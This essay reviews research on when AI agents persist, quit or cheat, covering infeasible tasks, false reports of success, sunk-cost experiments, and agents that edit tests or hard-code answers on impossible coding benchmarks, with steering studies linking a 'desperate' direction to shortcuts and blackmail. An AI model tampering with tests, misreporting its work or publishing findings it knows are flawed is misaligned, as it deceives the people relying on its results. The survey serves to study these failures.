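Some tasks are impossible from the start, such as paying a bill when none of an agent's tools can make payments. The agent should stop at once, regardless of how much effort the task takes or what else it could do, but agents often carry on. They also stop early on tasks they could have finished.

### Tasks with a missing tool

Cheng and colleagues made 1,036 infeasible tasks by removing tools from solvable ones, and told agents to answer STOP when they lacked a tool. To choose which tools to remove, they ran three strong models on each original task and picked the tools that every successful run had used. Two people checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that about 95% of those were infeasible.

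All nine models continued too often. The average rate of continuing with an infeasible task ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. GPT-5.5 used about 1,300 tokens when it stopped and 6,000 when it continued and failed.

The models had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it. The experiment therefore tests expectancy, an agent's initial estimate (p) of its chance of success, rather than whether repeated failure makes it quit.

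Some of the errors may have causes other than misjudging p. The largest Qwen model continued slightly more often with written-out reasoning than without it (44.7% against 40.0%), partly because, instead of answering STOP, it suggested outside services the user could try. It seems to have detected that it lacked the tool. The largest Llama 3.1 model also did worse than a smaller one, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded staying engaged over refusing.

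Splitting the work between two models helped. Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of infeasible tasks on its own, but with only 2.6% when it planned the work and another model carried it out. Across the eight pairs tested, the rate ranged from 2.6% to 19.6%. The planner has to list what the task needs before either model calls a tool, which probably reveals what is missing. However, a system that answered STOP to every task would score 0%, so a low rate is only good if the system still attempts the solvable tasks.

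Cheng and colleagues also count the infeasible tasks that each model completed correctly, and suggest that the models had memorised the answers. But for each of the nine models, this count equals the number of tasks on which the model continued (678 for Qwen3.5-9B), so the counts probably include failures. In a manual check of 100 such cases, the model answered without calling any of the required tools in 91. Much of the apparent persistence here may be quick answers from memory or guesses.

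### Acting without a task

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed the agent's goal instead of its tools. They took moments from the middle of real runs in three simulated settings (household chores, science experiments and an online shop) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions, its surroundings and the available actions, and it could ask what the task was.

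GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in the household setting, 94.6% in the shop setting and 36.7% in the science setting. The other four models did so in 41.9% to 99.2% of responses, depending on the setting. In some responses, the model noted that the task was missing and then acted anyway.

The baseline rule can't explain this, because without a goal there is no success to value or expect. Whether the agent acted depended on whether the next step looked obvious. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when its history suggested a particular step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination. In the shop, the obvious step was sometimes to buy the product, so the pattern could be mistaken for a goal gradient even though the agent had no goal.

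Habit is a better explanation, and Liu and colleagues have some evidence for it. As they trained seven models on recorded runs, the models' attention to the task description declined overall. In most settings, the models also became more likely to repeat the recorded action after the researchers changed the task to one for which that action was wrong. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

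The nearest human comparison may be Orne's volunteers, who kept adding up random digits without knowing why. They assumed the experimenter had a purpose, and an agent given a list of available actions might similarly infer that somebody wants it to act. The agent study looked at one response at a time, so it doesn't show how long an agent would continue.

### Stopping before the work is done

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write a whole software library from a long description, starting with an empty folder. The benchmark had 104 tasks and no limit on turns. It scored each attempt by running the original library's tests, which the agents never saw. The table shows three of the models.

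| Model | Average turns | Declared finished in under 100 turns | Never declared finished | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 180.7 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 70.2 | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |

The benchmark counts a run as an early termination if the agent declares it finished in under 100 turns. That cutoff is arbitrary, since a quick agent could finish sooner. But scores rose steadily as the researchers raised the cap on turns from 50 to 200, so the later turns usually helped. Extra turns alone were not enough, though, since Kimi-k2 averaged 275 turns and passed only 22.7% of the tests.

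*NL2Repo-Bench* attributes Qwen3-Thinking's early stops to overconfidence, suggesting that the model reasons its way to the conclusion that its code works and skips the tests. This hypothesis has a close human parallel in Vancouver's overconfident Mastermind players. An agent that detects no gap between its work and the goal has no reason to continue, even if another turn would take little effort.

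GPT-5 had a different problem. It often stopped to ask whether it should go on, and in this experiment nobody answered. I would not call this quitting. With a user present, asking costs one turn and can prevent a lot of wasted work, so a model trained to help people may have learned to treat handing the decision back as a good outside option. The benchmark made that option worthless. (The "never declared finished" column also includes runs that timed out.)

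### Giving up, or believing the work is finished

A log that ends early doesn't show whether the agent gave up or thought it had succeeded. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) define premature termination as stopping before the task is complete, which covers both cases. They separate it from missed termination, where an agent carries on after completing the task, and from loops, where it repeats earlier steps for no reason. Diagnosing failures from logs is also hard. Among the language models they tested alone, GPT-5.1 did best, and it was right only 18% of the time.

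*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) partly avoided this problem by scoring what an agent did separately from what it reported. The agents moved around simulated houses doing jobs such as turning on a lamp. They saw only what was in front of them, were not told whether an action had worked, and had to end each job with a report.

Two models reached the goal about equally often but differed greatly in how often they reported it correctly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the goal in 40.4% of episodes and also reported it correctly in 37.1%. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 39.9% but reported it correctly in only 17.4%. In about half of the episodes where InternVL reached the goal, it never reported anything and mostly kept walking around until its steps ran out. None of the models of human quitting predicts this from an agent that has detected its own success, because it has nothing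 left to gain. InternVL most likely didn't detect that it had reached the goal.

Other models reported too soon. Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% of its episodes with a false report, and GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% that way. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The agent may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to quit, and the researchers say their data can't distinguish the two.

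In a second experiment, the researchers told agents when their path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Claude Sonnet 4's average episode grew from 6.8 steps to 10.8, and its false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but correctly reported successes rose by less than one point. Some of its false reports may therefore have come from misjudgement, although the new messages could just have prompted it to try again.

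Changing the scoring could better separate the two explanations. Agents in this experiment could report failure, but doing so honestly earned no more than falsely claiming success. If an honest report of failure earned some credit and the agents knew it, an agent that wanted to quit should start admitting failure, while one that believed it had finished should not.

An agent can also submit work it knows is flawed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried out a research project from first idea to final report. Stopping early and two related faults together made up about 3% of the 12,712 failures recorded. But in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own work and then reported its original conclusion unchanged.

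In one of these runs, the agent compared a neural network with a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use. The network had barely learned anything, and the agent wrote in its review that this made the main result "uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the claim that the simple method was 22.4% better.

Fei and colleagues suggest that the agent leaves the problem unrepaired because the review is just more text, and nothing requires the agent to act on it. This is simpler than explaining the behavior by Hockey's compensatory control, in which people protect the visible goal and let quality slip. The behavior looks similar, but people lower their standards to save effort, and this repair would have taken almost none, since one extra line with a standard comparison would have helped.

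Another run looks more like foraging, where an animal leaves a patch once it finds too little food there. The agent's score was its average across six sub-problems. It identified the one that was lowering the average, made one unsuccessful attempt at it, and decided that the data were too limited. It then spent the rest of its budget improving a sub-problem on which it already beat the best published result. Fei and colleagues treat this as a mistake, because even a partial recovery on the worst sub-problem would have been worth more. But the agent would have been right to move on if the data really were too limited for it to make progress.

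These figures come mostly from an AI judge. It agreed well with human experts overall, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in its labels for this group of failures. All runs had fixed limits on time and tokens, which may have caused some of the early stops.

### Thinking less about the hardest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the result that most resembles a human effort curve. It tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four kinds of puzzle that could be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks. The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each attempt.

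As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote more reasoning and their accuracy gradually fell. Near the point where accuracy collapsed to zero, they began to write less, although they were far below the token limit.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, raised several objections. One is that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, so the models could not have solved those versions. Thinking less about them would be sensible, though Lawsen doesn't show that the models recognised them as impossible. This objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution.

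Lawsen also argues that the models could explain the solution but not fit it into their answers. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks exceed the output limit. The developer Simon Willison similarly said that the puzzles can get hard enough to make models run out of output tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, and the moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped because they misjudged how much room they had. In a replication, one model cut its output short "to avoid making this too long".

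Later evidence supports that suggestion for at least one model. In most of its failures in Igbinedion's Tower of Hanoi study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave up and said it lacked the room to finish. If the model estimates that finishing is impossible, and not just that it takes a lot of effort, its p is too low, regardless of the value of c.

When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens. This result comes from only a few trials, and the program is a textbook example that the models may have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving models an explicit algorithm did not help them. Knowing the method is evidently not enough to carry out hundreds of moves, and the original task did not let models write a program instead, which would have taken less effort.

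As puzzles got harder, the models reasoned more and then less, as motivational intensity theory broadly predicts. One of the results that don't fit the theory also has a human parallel. On easy puzzles, models often found the right answer early and went on exploring wrong ones, much as Stanek and Richter's participants squeezed with more than twice the force they needed.

The theory explains the fall less well, because it predicts a sudden drop to nothing and the models' reasoning declined gradually. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts at each level, so the gradual decline could come from averaging full attempts with immediate exits, as it may have in the handgrip studies. The lengths of the individual attempts would show whether this happened. The theory is also about how hard someone works at a given moment, whereas a token count is closer to a measure of how long they keep going.

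The expected value of control predicts a gradual fall without any such mixture. Suppose that f units of thinking solve a puzzle of difficulty D with probability 1 − e^(−f/D), success is worth R, and each unit of thinking costs 1. The best amount of thinking is then

f = D ln(R/D)

As an illustration, setting R to 10 gives 2.3 units of thinking at a difficulty of 1, 3.7 at 4, 1.8 at 8 and none at 10. The corresponding chances of success are 90%, 60%, 20% and zero. As difficulty rises, thinking first increases, then decreases once the extra chance of success no longer justifies more thinking.

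Matching the shape of the curve is weak evidence that a model weighs effort against reward, though, because the model may write answers of a length that was common in its training. Varying the reward would again be a better test. If R doubles to 20, the formula predicts that the peak will move from a difficulty of about 3.7 to about 7.4, but the peak would stay where it was if answer length were only a habit from training.

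### Whether a forecast of success decides when an agent stops

In the baseline rule, p matters because it changes what the worker does next. Agents' stated judgements often seem only weakly linked to their next actions. Liu's agents sometimes noted that they had no task and acted anyway, and Fei's agents called their own results worthless and published them. The forecasts in *BAGEN* can't show whether the link is any stronger, because the models made them in a replay, not during the original runs.

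An agent's stated forecast may also differ from whatever drives its behaviour. Similarly, in Meyniel's handgrip tasks, what made people feel exhausted did not match what made them stop. Asking an agent for its forecast mid-run could also change what it does next, so it would be safer to ask a separate copy.

Feather's design would test the link more directly. Researchers could give agents the same infeasible task, tell some that 70% of earlier attempts had succeeded and others that 5% had, and let them stop at any time without penalty. If expectancy determines how long agents persist, the first group should make more attempts before quitting. If habit does, both groups should stop at about the same point, even if their stated forecasts differ.

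## Do agents show sunk-cost effects?

An agent may persist with a failing approach because it expects the approach to work, out of habit, or because of the work it has already done. To look for this last cause, the sunk-cost effect, some researchers give models the hypothetical scenarios that psychologists use with people and ask the models what they would do. Others give agents a task and observe when they change approach.

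### Staw's experiment with a language model

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) ran Staw's investment experiment 2,000 times on OpenAI's o4-mini. In half of the runs, the model first chose which of two divisions to fund and was then told that keeping its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it played a newcomer whose predecessor had made that choice. In every run, it then divided another $20 million between the divisions.

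When the chosen division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had chosen it and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw's students, by contrast, gave more to a division that had done badly if they had chosen it themselves. Good results raised the division's share by at least $9 million whoever had chosen it, so the model's allocations depended mostly on performance.

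The half-million-dollar gap is weak evidence that responsibility makes the model more cautious. The model picked the division in one condition, and the researchers picked it at random in the other. If the model usually picked the same division, the gap may partly reflect a difference between the two divisions.

Two other conditions produced heavy investment in failing divisions. In the first, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results. They escalated in 99.2% of 251 runs when they decided together as peers, and in 46.2% of 249 runs when one decided and the other only advised. By contrast, a single responsible model had never given a failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

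The analysis may contain a mistake. The average shares of money given to the consumer division are listed as 0.462 and 0.992, identical to the escalation rates, but the overall average is listed as 0.487. Since the two groups are almost equal in size, those shares would give an overall average of about 0.73. The peer result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In the second condition, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. It gave that division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget. But the executive's stock options were tied to the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying a child's college fees, so supporting the division could have been a way to protect his own money. In the baseline rule, the options raise R, and past spending need not have affected the allocation.

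The prompt also described the executive as facing sunk costs, and the study had no comparison group without these pressures. One check would be to tie the options to the rival division instead. If the model then gave the money to the rival, it was acting on the character's financial interests. If it kept funding the old division, commitment would be a better explanation.

### Rejecting the investment, but less firmly

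Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Bose compared how often the model continued a project with and without a sentence about earlier spending. The 12 conditions, with about 160 answers each, varied the story, the model's assigned personality and whether the prompt named the effect. The difference was exactly zero in nine conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others, or about three answers in 160.

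However, Bose told readers in the stories that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A reader who accepts this should stop whether or not money has been spent, so the earlier spending could have little effect on the answer. Bose compares the result with an effect of about 35 points in people, but that figure comes from studies that used other stories, and people might also have stopped if they had read Bose's.

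Sunk costs can change a model's probabilities without changing its choice. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options and returns a probability for each, on a task from Arkes and Blumer's study and an edited version of it. Jev rejected the investment in all 2,000 responses, but earlier spending still raised the probability it gave to investing.

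| Version | No earlier spending | Earlier spending, "No" listed first | Earlier spending, "Yes" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 7.12% | 5.92% |
| Edited | 0.00% | 9.16% | 9.39% |

These changes look small partly because the probabilities started so close to zero. From 1.00% to 7.12%, the odds of investing rose by a factor of 7.6. If earlier spending multiplied the odds by the same factor in a more balanced case, it would turn a 30% chance of investing into a 76% chance. (This is only an illustration, since the experiment included no balanced case.)

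Bose's experiment would probably have detected a shift as large as the one in the edited version. Jev always returns its most probable option, but Bose sampled the answers, so a 9% chance of continuing would have produced about 14 decisions to continue in 160 answers, or somewhat fewer at the sampling setting used. The two models, or the two sets of stories, therefore seem to differ. Jev's shift is not necessarily an error. Like some of Arkes and Blumer's students, Jev may have treated earlier spending as a sign that somebody had good reason to believe in the project.

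Other results are mixed. Bose cites a comparison of eight models in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible. Imperatrice and colleagues cite a study that found little sensitivity to sunk costs and another in which the strength and direction of the effect varied between models and conditions.

### Models that have read about the experiment

Language models were probably trained on many descriptions of these experiments, including the results and the lesson that people should ignore sunk costs. A model that recognises the scenario could therefore copy the human mistake or avoid it.

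Bose's prompts sometimes named the effect under study. One test was based on Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B went along with them in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. Naming the sunk-cost effect, however, didn't change the result, and neither did replacing the textbook stories with invented projects. The null result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the model recognising a particular story, but the model could still have applied the general lesson about sunk costs to a new one.

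A model can answer a famous problem correctly and still get a similar one wrong. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The job alone must be at least as likely as the combination. Jev was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one. Its sunk-cost answers didn't reverse, although in the edited story earlier spending raised the probability of investing more. Barkett's prompts stayed close to Staw's experiment and used the same sums of money, so o4-mini may have recognised it.

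Models may also be less likely to copy people when doing so leads to a worse outcome. In the loss-aversion tasks in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), models favoured the currency that humans preferred, but less strongly as this choice became more costly. A model that copies human habits only when it loses little by doing so would probably not show the sunk-cost effect in Bose's stories, which describe continuing as a bad deal.

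### Staying with a goal

A model can less easily rely on textbook answers in a game, because it has to make many choices that affect the rest of play. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave several models a text version of the fishing game, in which switching to another kind of animal empties the net. They ran each model 40 times and estimated how much better switching had to be before the model was as likely to switch as to stay. This figure is zero for an ideal player.

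Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed too long by about as much as people do. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimated advantage needed to make switching as likely as staying was infinite.

A tendency to repeat choices could explain this behaviour, although it looks like an extreme sunk-cost effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated its choices in another of Molinaro's games, where it had no progress to lose. Players chose one of six goals on each trial and tried to work out the sequence of actions that achieved it. In a version with invented words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same goal as on the previous trial 94% of the time, although it succeeded on only 17% of trials.

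### Dead ends in a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied agents that searched small collections of documents about invented people and organisations. One question asked which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. A chain of four documents led to the answer, while an irrelevant chain led from the event's organising committee to a different organisation.

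Before the agent started, the researchers filled its history with ten searches along the wrong chain and their results, as if the agent had made them. The control history had the same length and structure, but its searches returned unrelated documents. The agent could then make 12 search or read calls of its own. The researchers counted it as having switched if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the right chain.

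With no history, every model switched in every trial. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model switched after the two kinds of history. The last column, from a separate comparison, shows how much higher the switch rate was, in percentage points, when the prompt described the earlier work as somebody else's.

| Model | Neutral history | Dead-end history | Difference when the work was another's |
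|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 93.3 | −1.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 92.5 | −0.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 100 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Opus 5 | 100 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 96.4 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87.0 | 23.5 | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100 | 82.6 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100 | 100 | −0.5 |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after dead ends than after a neutral history, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points. The two histories were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. But the largest drop was Qwen3-Next's, and the other models still switched in more than 80% of trials. The measure may also miss delays, since an agent that wasted several searches before switching scored the same as one that switched immediately.

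### Whose work it was

If agents stayed on the wrong chain to justify their own decisions, they should have switched more often when the earlier work was someone else's. To test this, Xiao and Yu listed the earlier steps in the prompt, either as work the agent had done so far or as notes from a previous assistant. No model showed a detectable difference in how often it switched between the two versions. The largest difference was in Qwen3-Next, which switched less often when the work was described as another assistant's, the opposite of what self-justification predicts.

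This counts against self-justification, but not decisively. The ownership test used a written list and the main experiment used a history of searches and results, but the agent had not done the work in either case. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar test, in which the prompt attributes a past decision either to the model or to somebody else. If a model treats "you did this" as just another fact in the prompt, it has nothing of its own to justify in either test.

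The agents may still have wanted to avoid waste, since abandoning another assistant's work wastes it too. But other explanations don't involve past effort. The dead-end history gave agents names to follow up, and they may not have known that the chain led nowhere. The prompt after it told them to continue from where they had left off. An agent that thought the committee was a promising lead would have had good reason to follow it, because its p was still high.

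Some agents counted as not having switched may have stopped too early rather than continued for too long. The count included any agent that accepted the organisation at the end of the wrong chain as the answer and stopped searching.

### Copying what is already in the text

Agents may also repeat earlier actions simply because those actions are in the text they read. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). Each model had to choose a tool call. After one call failed, the harness added the call and its error message to the history, as most harnesses do.

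The probability that the model would choose a particular call, out of four possible calls, rose from 0.06 before the call failed to 0.54 afterwards, even though the error message should have lowered it. To separate the effect of the message from the effect of the call, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral one that didn't say whether the call had worked. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect, while an instruction not to repeat the call didn't help.

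Imitation of this kind could look like a sunk-cost effect, because a longer history of failed work gives the model more text to copy. It would also explain why ownership made no difference, since both versions of Xiao and Yu's list contained the same searches. But Gumaan's models were far smaller than most of Xiao and Yu's, and copying weakened as models got larger. Repeating a call exactly is also simpler than making new searches along the same chain.

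To separate imitation from a real sunk-cost effect, researchers could keep the earlier searches the same and change only their stated cost. For example, the prompt could say that each search had cost either one cent or $100, that the money was gone, and that all further searches were free. If past spending matters, agents should be slower to leave the wrong chain after the $100 searches. If they are only imitating their earlier searches, the cost should make no difference, because the searches they could copy are identical.

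### When agents do the work themselves

In an exploratory experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents no history and instead made the agents' first five searches favour the wrong chain. Opus 5 made a sixth search in 99.5% of trials and switched in 85% of those. Qwen3-Next made a sixth search in only 25 of 200 trials, but switched in 24 of them.

Qwen3-Next therefore rarely stayed on the wrong chain once it had a real chance to leave. More often, it stopped searching too soon. The 25 trials may be unusual, because the agent was probably more likely to keep searching when it was uncertain about what it had found. Sweis's waiting task had the opposite selection problem, since the animals still waiting were the ones most inclined to stay.

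## When agents switch to shortcuts

An agent that keeps failing a test can continue, stop, or take a shortcut, such as editing the test. Researchers have measured how often agents take shortcuts and have begun to study what changes inside the models beforehand.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

An agent can pass a test by solving the problem or by taking a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity with coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification. A language model altered the tests in two established collections, one of self-contained algorithm problems and one of repairs to real software projects. If a function should return 4, the "one-off" version of its test expects 5. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so the function has to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. An agent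 can pass only by violating the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents take shortcuts.

There are 103 algorithm problems and 349 repairs, each in both versions. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original correct solution could still pass. Agents could read and edit the test files, submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. The researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

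GPT-5 still took a shortcut in 54% of the conflicting repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. GPT-5's rate was 76% on the one-off repairs but 2.9% on the one-off algorithm problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as treating the test as a special case in the code.

### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often agents took shortcuts on the algorithm problems. With the two loosest of four prompts, GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts in more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 did so in 1% and o3 in 33%. The loosest prompt asked for code that followed the specification and passed all the tests, so an agent could reasonably have thought the tests took priority. But the rates were also above 85% with the second-loosest prompt, which mentioned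 only the specification. Wording mattered less on the repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

In these experiments, when an agent stopped and explained the problem, the harness reported a failed submission and required the agent to use its remaining turns. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a version in which an agent could end the run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's shortcut rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The option also slightly lowered scores on the ordinary, solvable tasks, presumably because agents sometimes flagged tasks they could have finished.

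The baseline rule can explain why an exit helps. Suppose that passing the tests is worth 10 to an agent and each honest attempt costs 1. A shortcut always passes, but breaking the instructions costs 7, so it is worth 3. If stopping is worth nothing, the agent should work honestly as long as p, its chance of success, is above 0.4, and then take the shortcut. If an honest report is worth 4, the agent should stop and report once p falls below 0.5, and it should never take the shortcut. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

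Claude Opus 4.1 may have used the exit less because it didn't always treat its solution as a shortcut, and an agent that judges its solution legitimate has no reason to flag anything. In one case, the model wrote code that contradicted the specification and justified this as compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task or made up an excuse.

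### Newer models

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five newer models on 20 small Python tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In 120 runs each, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never took a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol took one in 86% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. The reasoning of these three models recognised the conflict in 95% of cases, but their reports clearly disclosed it in only 27%.

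When asked what it would do in a series of workplace dilemmas, GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut, but its answers were a poor predictor of what it did.

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicts it. With that sentence in place, no agent took a shortcut in 280 runs with seven models. Under the original instructions, a task would be accepted when all its tests passed, so an honest solution was bound to fail. The new sentence let an honest solution count as success, which raises p in the baseline rule from zero to nearly one.

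METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also found a high rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model on its software tasks than by any other public model it had run in the same harness.

Claude models have not had low shortcut rates in every study. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of taking them, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A warning in the prompt about valid methods lowered the average by only about six percentage points. These results don't contradict Ozer and Nti's, because the two models they tested are newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and the tasks were very different. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users reported in earlier ones.

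### A direction that rises with each failure

As a language model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to a concept, measure how strongly that direction is present, and steer the model by adding or subtracting it.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then recorded its activations as it read them. They also gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. One task required a function that added up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model's first solution was correct but too slow. The model later noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical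 property, and used this to write a fast function that passed the tests but would fail on other lists.

The "desperate" direction was weak at the first attempt, rose after each failure, was strongest when the model considered a shortcut, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. Adding this direction made shortcuts more common across similar tasks, while adding the "calm" direction made them less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that, in a separate test of whether an early version of the model would blackmail someone, steering towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%.

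When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model took more shortcuts and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", shortcuts rose by just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. Someone who checked only the text for signs of distress would have missed those cases.

### Steering away from "this is going badly"

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a direction in models' activations that represents a task going badly rather than an emotion. They had each of three models write stories about 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or merging two versions of code. In some stories the work advanced, and in others fixes failed or broke something else. The stories contained no shortcuts, and the models were told not to use emotional language. The direction is the difference between a model's average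 activations for the two kinds of story.

To check the direction, the researchers showed the models a failed test and a sentence giving the number of failures so far and the length of the test run in seconds. Activation along the direction rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds, so it wasn't just a response to larger numbers.

They then compared 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B took a shortcut on an ImpossibleBench task with 48 in which it didn't. In the ten turns before the shortcut, the strength of the direction rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points in the other runs. After the shortcut, it fell to 0.8%, close to its level on a solvable task. In runs that kept failing honestly, it was still 5.6% at the end.

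No fixed level predicted a shortcut. Of the runs without a shortcut, 73% at some point reached the level at which other runs took one. The rise within a run was a better predictor, though far from conclusive. In a random pair of runs, one with a shortcut and one without, the run with the shortcut would have the larger rise 77% of the time.

Steering changed the shortcut rate on two impossible tasks. In the table, the dose is the amount added or subtracted, as a fraction of the overall size of the activations.

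| Dose | Shortcuts on the first task | Shortcuts on the second task |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | – |
| −0.375 | 10% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| None | 97% | 41% |
| +0.125 | – | 75% |
| +0.25 | – | 87% |

At a dose of −0.25, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. In runs without a shortcut, it kept submitting honest fixes until it reached the submission limit. Runs that ended in a shortcut reached it later, at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. At +0.25, the model noticed the contradiction just as often but gave up on honest fixes sooner. Steering away from "going badly" therefore replaced many shortcuts with more persistence at an impossible task, when the best response would have been to stop and report the problem.

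The zero shortcut rate at the strongest dose, −0.5, is misleading. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. It took no shortcuts because it no longer detected a need for them. The model also solved an ordinary version of the task in all 20 attempts at this dose, so evaluating it only on solvable tasks would not have revealed the problem.

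Part of the reduction at −0.25 may come from disturbing the model in any meaningful way, since subtracting a "nostalgia" direction also lowered the shortcut rate, from 97% to 83%. But subtracting "going badly" lowered the rate much more than subtracting "desperate", which lowered it to 64%, or a direction for impossible tasks, which lowered it to 80%. The steering doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a shortcut. That natural rise probably accounts for only some of the shortcuts the model takes without steering.

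### Models that behave differently

In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction tracked failure but did not distinguish the runs that ended in shortcuts. The researchers gave the model solvable programming problems and access to a function that returned the answer, but told it not to use the function. Values along the direction were high throughout the runs that used the function, and just as high in runs that failed without using it.

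Subtracting the direction lowered GPT-OSS-20B's shortcut rate from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise the rate. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also steered with two random directions for comparison. One had no effect, but the other cut shortcuts to one in 146 runs, and the model wrote three times as much and solved 60% of the problems honestly. This makes the drop to 4.0% hard to attribute to "going badly", since anything that makes this model reason for longer may reduce its shortcuts.

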